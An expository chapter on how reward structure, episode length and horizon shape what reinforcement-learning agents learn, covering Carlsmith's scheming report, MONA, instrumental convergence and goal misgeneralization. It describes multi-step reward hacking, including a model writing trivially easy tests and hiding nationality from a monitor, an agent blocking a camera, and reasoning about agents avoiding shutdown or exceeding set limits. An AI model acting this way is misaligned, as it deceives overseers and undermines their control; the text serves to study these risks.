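After 100 rounds, only about 14% of investors have more than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes account for the average. An investor can do better by betting only part of the money. The *Kelly criterion*, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For this bet the fraction is a quarter, and typical wealth then grows by about 0.6% per round.

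Multiplication alone does not cause the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023) studies rewards that lose a fixed percentage of their value at each step after the agent receives them. With an endless future and ordinary discounting, this depreciation multiplies the value of every policy by the same constant, so the best policy does not change. The coin-toss game differs because each result also changes the size of every later bet.

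*Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) tested what deep reinforcement learners do in such games. In the first game, a safe choice multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky choice halves it with probability $p$ and doubles it otherwise. The risky choice has the higher average when $p$ is below 0.53, but it gives faster typical growth only when $p$ is below 0.37. At $p$ = 0.45, the risky choice multiplies average wealth by 1.33 and typical wealth by 1.07.

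Agents that played a single round per episode switched to the safe choice near 0.53, as an agent maximising average wealth should. When agents carried their money from one round to the next over several rounds, the switching point moved towards 0.37. In a second game, actor–critic agents chose what fraction of their wealth to bet, and the bet either tripled the stake or left a fifth of it. The agents tended to bet all or nothing when episodes lasted one round, but came close to the Kelly fraction when episodes lasted up to 20 rounds.

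Verbruggen and colleagues describe this as giving the agent information about time. The network's only input is still the agent's current wealth, so the agent gets this information by experiencing the results of its earlier bets. They present the approach as a way to reach the best policy without changing the reward.

But the reward in the second game is the increase in wealth over the episode, and betting everything still maximises the average increase. With an even chance of winning, 20 rounds of betting everything multiply average wealth by about 12,000. Roughly 87% of that average comes from episodes with at least 18 wins, which happen about once in 5,000. A learner that rarely sees such an episode will adjust to the common ones, in which it loses nearly all its money. The agents therefore seem to have learned the Kelly fraction because they estimated their objective badly. With more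 experience, or a method better at learning from rare events, they might go back to betting everything.

That mistake benefits an owner with a single fortune. Using the logarithm of wealth as the measure of success produces the same behaviour more dependably, because maximising its average also maximises long-run growth. However, the designer then has to know in advance that the gains multiply.

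## Horizon: how far ahead a trained agent looks

The betting agents learned to bet more cautiously when their episodes lasted up to 20 rounds instead of one, so the length of an episode can change what an agent learns. It does not follow that an agent trained on 20-round episodes looks 20 rounds ahead. Researchers use the word "horizon" for several quantities, and one can be long while the others are short:

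| Horizon | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discount horizon | Roughly how many steps of future reward count in training | 100 steps at γ = 0.99 |
| Episode length | How many steps pass before later rewards stop counting | 20 steps in the workshop |
| Depth of look-ahead | How many future steps the agent works out before it acts | Up to seven moves in Leela's chess network |
| Goal horizon | How far in the future the outcomes lie that the agent acts to bring about | Unknown for most trained agents |
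| METR's time horizon | How long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |

Engineers choose the discount factor and usually the episode length, but they have to find the other three by testing the trained agent. A language model that writes a thirty-year retirement plan works out consequences decades away, but perhaps only to get a high rating from the user a minute later. In that case, its look-ahead is long and its goal horizon is short. A workshop agent that builds out of habit looks no steps ahead, even though its builds pay off up to 19 steps later.

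An experimenter could estimate an agent's goal horizon by cancelling later gains at various distances and telling the agent. If cancelling a gain ten steps away changes the agent's behaviour, but cancelling one a thousand steps away never does, the goal horizon is probably between ten and a thousand steps.

### What METR measures

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates a model's horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.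 METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

This metric measures capability, not patience. The hours are the time a person would need, and a model may finish the same task in minutes. The model may also never have to turn down a small reward along the way. A very patient model could still fail at five-minute tasks because it programs badly.

The result also depends on the tasks. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research assignments without human help, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour assignments, up from 13%. A 50% horizon on this work would be a few hours at most.

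Long projects are also harder because later stages build on earlier ones. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes 32 everyday projects that can take thousands of steps across simulated websites and services. The best model completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no model finished a whole project. The models did substantially worse on the same subtasks inside a project than in isolation. They failed to keep a long piece of work on course, which can happen whatever a model's goal horizon is.

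### After the last reward

The return counts only rewards within the episode, so an action that improved the next run of the workshop would get the same update as one that ruined it. Training therefore gives the agent no direct reason to act to benefit anything after the episode, and it discourages such actions only if they reduce reward before the episode ends.

We can therefore predict that, in the workshop, an agent that has learned to maximise the return from every state should not start the five builds when fewer than eight steps remain, because too little time is left to make up for the gathering it would miss. It should still finish the builds if they are nearly complete. With four builds complete and two steps left, one more build and one gather earn 3, while two gathers earn 2.

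Now compare this agent with one that acts to gather as much as possible over all time, and that expects its builds to survive closing time. Both arrive with nothing built:

| Steps left on arrival | Agent that maximises this episode | Reward | Agent that maximises all future gathering | Reward in this episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Builds, then gathers | 45 | Builds, then gathers | 45 |
| 8 | Builds, then gathers | 9 | Builds, then gathers | 9 |
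| 7 | Gathers | 7 | Builds, then gathers | 6 |
| 5 | Gathers | 5 | Builds | 0 |

If every training episode starts with 20 steps left, the two agents behave identically, so the reward does not favour either goal. Starting some episodes with fewer steps left would penalise the agent with the unlimited goal.

An agent that builds with five steps left may have an unlimited goal, or it may have learned to build first without ever having a reason to look at the clock. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by announcing on the sign that someone will demolish the builds at closing time. An agent that builds to benefit later runs should then gather instead, while one that builds from habit would keep building.

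### Two meanings of "episode"

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit that the designer decides to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly punishes the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no update can respond to anything later, and it may be much shorter.

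The two often coincide, but a designer cannot assume that they do. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that learns to predict the next token. The standard architecture lets the model reuse its internal work on one token when it predicts later ones. Training therefore also rewards work that helps it predict later tokens, even if someone calls each token a separate episode.

In the opposite case, an agent could gain by looking past the episode, but training does not encourage it. Suppose the workshop opens for five steps a day, and five builds on one day raise the reward for each gather from 1 to 3 on the next day only. Gathering on both days earns 10, while building on the first day and gathering on the second earns 15. If the designer treats each day as an episode, policy-gradient training credits five builds with 0 and five gathers with 5, so it makes building less likely. If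 the return covered both days, training would favour building on the first day.

The first kind of training need not favour building, even though an agent that builds ends up with more reward overall. The algorithm compares actions by the rewards it has assigned to them, not agents by their lifetime totals, and it assigns the second day's reward of 15 to the gathers that brought it in.

### Why longer episodes might still matter

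If a developer trains a model on episodes that last a month, the model has a direct reason to consider consequences up to a month away, but none to consider the year after. Training even penalises a model that gives up reward within the month for something later. Carlsmith calls this the most basic argument against goals that reach past the episode, and it applies equally to five-minute episodes. He makes one exception, for a model that earns high reward because it expects this to serve some other aim later, since training would not penalise a distant goal that led to the rewarded behaviour.

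He nevertheless thinks that long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If a goal in a neural network consists partly of many such habits, rather than a single entry that training could change in isolation, then a model trained on long episodes already has much of what it needs to pursue more distant outcomes, even if training never rewarded them.

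The argument is plausible, but no experiment supports it yet, and Carlsmith calls part of his intuition "very hazy". He considers whether a network might extend a one-month horizon to "indefinitely" more easily than a five-minute one, but sees no clear reason why one limit should be simpler than the other. The skills he describes also help an agent respect a deadline. For example, a manager who forecasts a company's cash well can tell more accurately when it is too late to invest.

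Developers may also try to instil distant goals with short episodes. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year for each reward, but it can reward actions that its staff expect to raise profit later. If this works, the model's goal horizon is longer than any delay developers could measure in training. The model might instead learn only to impress the staff. Carlsmith adds that relying on such forecasts makes it hard to tell which goal a model is learning. For example, a plan may seem likely to make the company successful in three years, while nobody can tell whether it will also do a lot of harm along the way.

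### Routes past the end of the episode

Researchers have proposed several ways an agent could acquire a goal horizon longer than its episodes. Experiments have tested selection across episodes and, less directly, leaks between episodes. For imitation and simplicity, there are arguments but no experiments.

#### Imitation of far-sighted people

Language models learn from text by people who save for retirement and make wills. A model that imitates them could acquire an interest in distant outcomes before reinforcement learning begins. Later training may strengthen that interest. As Carlsmith points out, developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb even if it would not go off for ten years, though the training conversation lasts only minutes.

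The same text, however, records plenty of short-sighted behaviour. A model can write like a far-sighted person in one conversation without acting for the same outcome in the next. It can also refuse to help with a bomb because it recognises the kind of request, without considering consequences ten years away. The economic habits that AlphaStar learned from human players help it later in the same game, so they are not evidence of a goal beyond that game.

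#### Simplicity

Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn to maximise coins over those ten minutes or over all time, and it might earn the same reward either way. If a network can represent the unlimited goal more simply, training might produce that goal. The simpler goal might even lead to more reward if it left more of the network free for finding coins.

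But a goal that is shorter to describe in English is not necessarily simpler for a network to compute. The workshop agent already receives the number of steps left as part of the state, so taking the deadline into account may require very little extra computation. Where the deadline matters, as in the last two rows of the table above, an agent pursuing the unlimited goal earns less reward.

Carlsmith's best evidence is an analogy with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and cannot have selected for concern about outcomes in a trillion years. Some people aim at such outcomes anyway. Selection over a limited period can therefore produce goals that extend beyond that period. The analogy doesn't establish that simplicity was the cause, since human culture also contributed, or how often the same would happen in a neural network.

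#### Leaks between episodes

Sometimes one episode affects the next because the designer cannot reset everything. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes this problem for agents that learn to operate phones. Restoring the whole system takes several minutes, so after each episode the software only returns to the home screen. Changes to files or the clipboard can survive into the next episode, and resetting the phone does not delete a social media post. The designers treat these leftover changes partly as useful practice for the real world, but they also occasionally do a full reset because the changes could make some tasks trivial.

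An agent could in principle use such a leak to prepare for a later episode. But as the daily workshop shows, an opportunity to prepare is not enough if the algorithm gives preparation no credit. Whether a leak matters therefore depends on the learning algorithm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this.

#### Selection across episodes

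Their experiment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The reward at each step depends on what the agent did last time and what it does now:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step and 1 less on the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues make training myopic by setting the discount factor γ to 0, so training credits each action only with its immediate reward. If this setting works as intended, the agent should learn to defect.

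Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always defected. The agent does not see its last action, so that action does not influence its current choice. The chance that it cooperated last time is therefore the same whichever action it takes now, and defecting earns 0.5 more reward.

The learners often cooperated once the researchers added an *outer loop*, a second process that selects among whole learners. Each learner still trained with γ = 0. The outer loop was *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The learners cooperated more often in larger populations and when selection was more frequent.

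One reason is that the outer loop covers several steps, so it can favour a learner that benefits from its own earlier cooperation. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every step. A learner that tends to cooperate now has probably cooperated before, so it is more likely to be receiving the better rewards in the bottom row of the table. The outer loop therefore copies that learner even though selection is based on only one step's reward.

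Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. To isolate the effect of a longer period, they used a policy-gradient method for the outer loop and had it maximise total reward over the interval. The agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. (Another set of five runs from the same study, which Carlsmith reprints, has two that cooperated.)

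Q-learning can go wrong here because it averages experience from periods when the agent behaved differently. Defecting usually earns −0.5 when the agent mostly defects, while cooperating usually earns 0 when it mostly cooperates. The averages can therefore make cooperation look at least as good as defection, although defecting would earn more at any given step. So setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that the agent will ignore the future.

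The remedy they tried, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the daily workshop, a different agent would gather on the day after the builds. Swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen without an outer loop, except in populations of ten with selection at every step, where it remained as high as 20%.

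Swapping failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news service that tries to predict what users will click. Showing a topic makes users more interested in it, and users who dislike the top story become less likely to return. The service can score higher by predicting better or by ending up with a more predictable audience. Population-based training raised accuracy sooner and made the users' interests drift faster and further. Once accuracy exceeded 60%, the audience changed more than under an ordinary learner with the same accuracy.

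These experiments show that selection across episodes can reward preparation for later ones, even if the inner learning algorithm does not. Their agents were extremely small, though. In the prisoner's dilemma they had a single adjustable number, and the reward made the advantage of cooperating easy to find. Large models also go through outer loops when developers compare versions and keep the best one. Carlsmith cautions that such loops may select far more weakly than the gradient updates inside them. Picking one winner from 1,000 candidates provides at most about ten bits of information, too little to select for a complicated strategy unless the gradient has already produced most of it. Selection also rewards behaviour, so an agent that cooperates with its next step may have no representation of the future, and its goal horizon remains to be tested.

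### Optimising one step at a time

Developers may not need to give a model a long goal horizon to get useful long-term work from it. Carlsmith imagines an AI that suggests steps towards making a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, but whose only goal is to have each suggestion approved. If its supervisors can recognise good steps that they could not have thought of themselves, they may get a year-long plan that works, even though the AI looks no further ahead than their next decision.

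Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, $r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')$. MONA drops the second term and puts a judgment in its place:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \,\big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big].$$

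Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In the workshop, an overseer who knows what the fifth build does could add an approval of 2 to each of the first five builds. Building then brings 2 and gathering brings 1 until the fifth build is complete. After that, gathering brings 3 and building brings 0. The agent builds five times, gathers 15 times and earns 45 in ordinary reward. No update uses a reward from a later step, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

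MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want. An early action may set up a trick that earns reward later. If nobody notices the trick, ordinary training reinforces the early action as well. Under MONA, the later reward does not reinforce the early action, and the overseer has no reason to approve of that action.

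Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments, giving both methods the same step-by-step rewards in each comparison. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the second on whether the code passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The results were consistent across ten training runs per method.

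In the second environment, the same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without that information, because it had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the original application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while that of the model trained with MONA stayed the same.

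The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode is meant to end when the camera sees the first box fall in, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the algorithm optimised, and longer settings led the agent to block the camera. With one-step optimisation and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer setting to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it could do so at some settings without blocking the camera.

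Approval protects against such tricks only if it does not depend on results. In the loan task, the researchers also had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten text. The model started hinting at nationality again because the frozen copy responded to the hints. An overseer who simulates the rest of the task before approving may therefore bring the problem back.

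The drawback is that the agent learns to prepare only in ways the overseer understands. A workshop overseer who has never seen a fifth build would think the first four useless and withhold approval, so the agent would earn 20 by gathering instead of 45. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

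A compromise is to count the rewards of the next few steps and ignore later ones. In the workshop, a window of eight steps would make building worthwhile without any approval, by 9 to 8. But a window long enough for the agent to discover a good investment may also be long enough for it to discover a trick, as it was in the camera example. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose tricks they expect developers to detect by other means.

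MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as code that returns the expected answers to the visible tests, or remove goals that a model acquired elsewhere. In one run of the loan experiment, for example, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still hinted at nationality instead of mentioning it. The researchers suspect that it already avoided the subject before reinforcement learning, and that this affected what it learned. The two language-model environments lasted only two steps each, so they do not show how well MONA would work over a long project.

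### Agents that never start afresh

Training episodes have clear boundaries because the program resets the environment between them. Many newer products have no such boundaries. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced agents called Dots in September 2026, which each have their own cloud computer and keep working on a project after the user has left. Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark work in similar ways. What such an agent does on Monday can help or hinder it on Friday, even if it trained on tasks that ended after an hour.

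*Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes an experiment on this mismatch from *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues. They turned two established tests for agents, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which files, memory, conversation history and the effects of earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as leftovers and mistakes accumulated. Training agents on whole sequences, which Froger and colleagues call Seq-RL, made them more reliable, even on kinds of tasks that were not in the training. Voss gives no figures for the size of either effect, so the account supports little beyond the direction of the results.

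Other studies suggest that keeping earlier work can help agents as well as harm them. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that agents doing long data analyses took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in an analysis than early on, because they relied increasingly on their previous work. This may leave early errors undetected. When the experimenters reset the environment partway through, accuracy rose on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and fell where it had been doing well. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), five agents worked on a series of research tasks, either keeping their files and notes from earlier tasks or starting afresh each time. All five reached good solutions sooner on average when they kept their files and notes, but the advantage in the final results varied widely between agents and kinds of task.

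Training without resets has also helped robots. *CRONOS* (2026) compares robot policies trained in ordinary episodes with policies trained across several tasks without resetting the scene. On the first of four consecutive tasks, the two did about equally well. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after continuous training and 26% after episodic training, while another model succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. On the fourth, the first model's success rate was nearly twice as high with continuous training as with episodic training, and the second model's was three times as high. The continuously trained policies may just have become used to untidy scenes during training, so the result does not show that they tidied up for the next task.

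Whether they have a reason to do so depends on which rewards count toward each action's return. If each action is credited only with rewards from the current task, training without resets teaches an agent to cope with what earlier tasks left behind, but not to leave things in good order for later ones. If the return includes rewards from the whole sequence of tasks, the incentivized episode becomes as long as the sequence. An agent that trains on four tasks in a row then has a direct reason to label its files during the first three, but not during the fourth.

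## Prediction: what training conditions tell us about behaviour

The training conditions alone determine whether an agent has a reason to leave its files in order for later tasks. Anyone who knows the reward, discount factor and episode length can work out which behaviour would earn the most reward, and can expect a well-trained agent to come close to it.

Some researchers make a bolder prediction. They expect late rewards of almost any kind to produce agents that collect resources, keep their options open and resist interruption. The idea behind this is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known versions, in 2008 and 2012. Applied to training, the argument has four premises:

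1. A late reward specifies a result and leaves the intermediate steps open.
2. Some means, such as resources, access and open options, help to achieve most results.
3. Training finds these means and strengthens them.
4. The agent goes on using them after training, including where nobody wants it to.

If all four hold, a company that rewards an agent only for finishing month-long projects should expect the agent to acquire more money, computing power or permissions than the projects require.

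### What a late reward leaves open

Suppose the workshop gives a single reward of 1 at closing time if the agent's total is at least 20. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 actions, 545,969 reach that total. They range from gathering at every step to building 13 times, and they all earn the same reward.

This openness comes from the threshold, though, and has little to do with the delay. If the final reward equals the total, only one sequence earns 45, however late that reward comes.

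A learner can choose its own steps when the designer rewards a result and accepts any route to it. It loses that freedom when an overseer approves each step, as in MONA. Other parts of the training, such as a turn limit or pretraining on human text, also narrow its choices unintentionally. The first premise is true of many tasks, but predicting the learner's route also requires looking at these other conditions.

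### Means that serve most ends

A machine that triples the yield of wood is useless to an agent that collects clay, but money or a machine that triples the yield of everything helps an agent collect either one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves a formal version of this observation.

In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to a hall with three rooms. The agent must stay in the first room it enters, and each room gives a different reward per step. The four rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The best room is behind the left door in 6 of these assignments and behind the right door in 18, so going right is optimal in three-quarters of them.

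Turner and colleagues generalise this count. They start from any reward function and rearrange, in every possible way, which states receive which rewards. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then under certain conditions at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour the first action as the second. They also define the *power* of a state as the average of the best return an agent could get from there, taken over many reward functions:

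$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best possible return under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the hall with three rooms has a power of 0.75, and a corridor leading to only one room has a power of 0.5.

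The discount factor matters because the agent also receives rewards on the way to the rooms. Suppose it spends one step in the hall behind the right door or in a corridor behind the left door, and that all the rewards are independent and random between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the reward from that step counts, so each door is best half the time. The right door is best for 67.5% of goals at γ = 0.5 and 74.9% at γ = 0.9, approaching 75% as γ approaches 1. If the walk to the rooms were longer, the same effect would require a higher γ. The paper's most widely applicable results are for γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts.

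Shutdown leaves an agent with no further options. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. The best long-run policy therefore avoids the ghost for most reward functions one could attach to the game, including ones unrelated to points. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with a discount factor γ near 1 would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

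The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal. For example, a workshop agent that rarely builds at first can end up never building. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. If the designer rewards the left room, the optimal agent goes left, regardless of the 18 arrangements that favour the right door.

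Turner has since objected to using the theorem as evidence about trained networks. He prefers his later result with Prasad Tadepalli, which assumes only that changing a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it towards many different outcomes, not that it acts optimally.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to counting outcomes this way. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there is best for most goals. The two-door example has the same weakness. If the room on the left had ten corners, each with its own reward, 10 of the 13 outcomes would be on the left, and that door would be best for most goals.

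A sensible agent probably wouldn't care which sheep it counted, but that judgement relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without such knowledge. Counting the listed outcomes is informative only if real agents are about equally likely to care about each of them.

Thorstad also separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim. A developer predicting how an agent will behave at work needs only the second, but cannot infer it from the first. For example, five builds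 are useful to a workshop agent with 20 steps left, but whether it makes them depends on what it has learned.

### Whether training finds them

Training can reinforce a means to reward only if the agent tries it and the benefit arrives soon enough for training to credit it. Both conditions held in the StarCraft practice task, where agents rewarded only for producing marines learned to spend resources on barracks and supply depots. Mathematics problems give a model far fewer useful things to acquire. A model rewarded for correct answers gains nothing from money or from avoiding shutdown, because neither affects whether the answer is right.

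Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a language model through this kind of training. "RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, usually to a mathematics or programming problem. They took 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, and gave each the same 76 scenarios. These tested six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted actions. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour:

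| Stage of training | Responses showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first and last rows, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in 3. The 32-billion-parameter version's rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last stages. They suggest that training a model by checking its answers gives it little incentive to seek resources or preserve itself, and may narrow its range of responses.

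The decline is better supported than the peak. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses, but on only 55% at step 200, which is little better than chance. The test also cut off every response after 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some responses may have ended before reaching a plan, which would lower the score. And the scenarios test only what the model says it would do, not what it does. With these reservations, the result counts against the simplest version of the argument, because this model expressed fewer of these behaviours after training on outcome-only reward than before.

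*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to testing actions by putting language-model agents in realistic simulated tool environments, where they can violate a rule to help complete a task. Violations were rare overall and concentrated in particular conditions. Making rule-breaking more useful, or necessary for success, increased violations more than raising the stakes or threatening the model's existence did. There was no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user. These results suggest that someone predicting an agent's behaviour should look first at what it would gain from a forbidden action, and only then at how dramatic the prompt is.

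In 2026, developers also reported that long-running agents had exceeded the limits set for them, but such reports rarely include the controlled comparison needed to show that delayed reward was the cause.

### When a means becomes an end

The best-known evidence for the fourth premise comes from a maze with keys and chests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents to open chests, each of which used up one key. The agents received reward only for opening chests, not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

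The researchers then reversed the proportions. With twice as many keys as chests, an agent needed only half the keys, but it made detours to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The detours earned no extra reward and delayed the rewards available to it.

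Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was trained to do. They suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because it encountered them more often than rewards. The training levels also gave it little reason to learn otherwise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze and compares the true goal with a false one that also rewards collecting keys. The two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour on most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but usually to different behaviour on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, because the false goal requires long detours there.

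It is harder to say whether the agent had keys as a goal in themselves. A habit of walking to any visible key would produce the same detours without any representation of keys as a goal. The difference hardly matters for predicting the agent's behaviour in this maze, but it would matter if the keys were behind a locked door. An agent with the goal might look for a way in, while an agent with only the habit might ignore the keys.

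Examining an agent's value function may not reveal what the agent is pursuing. In another game from the same study, CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin, which during training was always next to the wall at the far right of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right. Its value function gave the highest estimates near the wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall passable. If the policy had been following those estimates, the agent should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, but it went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy had learned to go right and the value function had learned to rate walls highly, but neither had learned about coins.

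More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the result, varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent found coins anywhere in the level. So it helps to know whether training ever separated a means from its end, even occasionally.

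Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from such results. The maze agents were simple and trained on only one kind of game, whereas language models are trained on text about nearly everything. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, it explained why that would be a mistake. But his question tested what the model knows, which doesn't guarantee that it would act accordingly. The models that managed a fruit and vegetable business often wrote that they should restock and then ordered too little.

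### Rewards that pay for the means

Agents can also get stuck on a means because the reward is wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse reward functions that confuse the reward a state gives with its value, which includes the rewards it leads to. Their example has three states. In the first, the agent receives nothing and has only a small chance of leaving at each step. If it leaves, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, then a goal state with a large reward, and then returns to the first state.

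If the chance of leaving is 1 in 100 and the goal is worth 100, a round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose someone sets the reward for the intermediate state to 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because it leads to something good. Staying there gives 5 per step, while going round gives 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, so the best policy under this reward is to stay there forever. That policy loses 1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

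Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the first state is hard enough to leave. They expect similar problems wherever agents cannot often return to high-reward states but can often return to unrewarding states that usually lead to them.

Such rewards arise easily when a program learns them from human choices. If people choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, a program designed on the assumption that people choose what they enjoy will infer that they like vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps by where those steps lead, a standard learning method recovers the value function and treats it as the reward. In an earlier study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top of a ladder on the way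 to a key and stayed there. Reaching the top rung was a sign of progress, and the agent kept receiving learned reward for it.

The same mechanism could make an agent avoid shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down and its learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, it gets the most reward by taking such steps indefinitely without ever shutting down.

In the keys-and-chests maze, the reward was correct but the agent learned something else. The agent on the ladder, by contrast, did what it was rewarded for. Adding levels with more keys than chests should help the first agent, but more varied levels would not help the second as long as it was still rewarded for standing on ladders.

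### Sparse or dense

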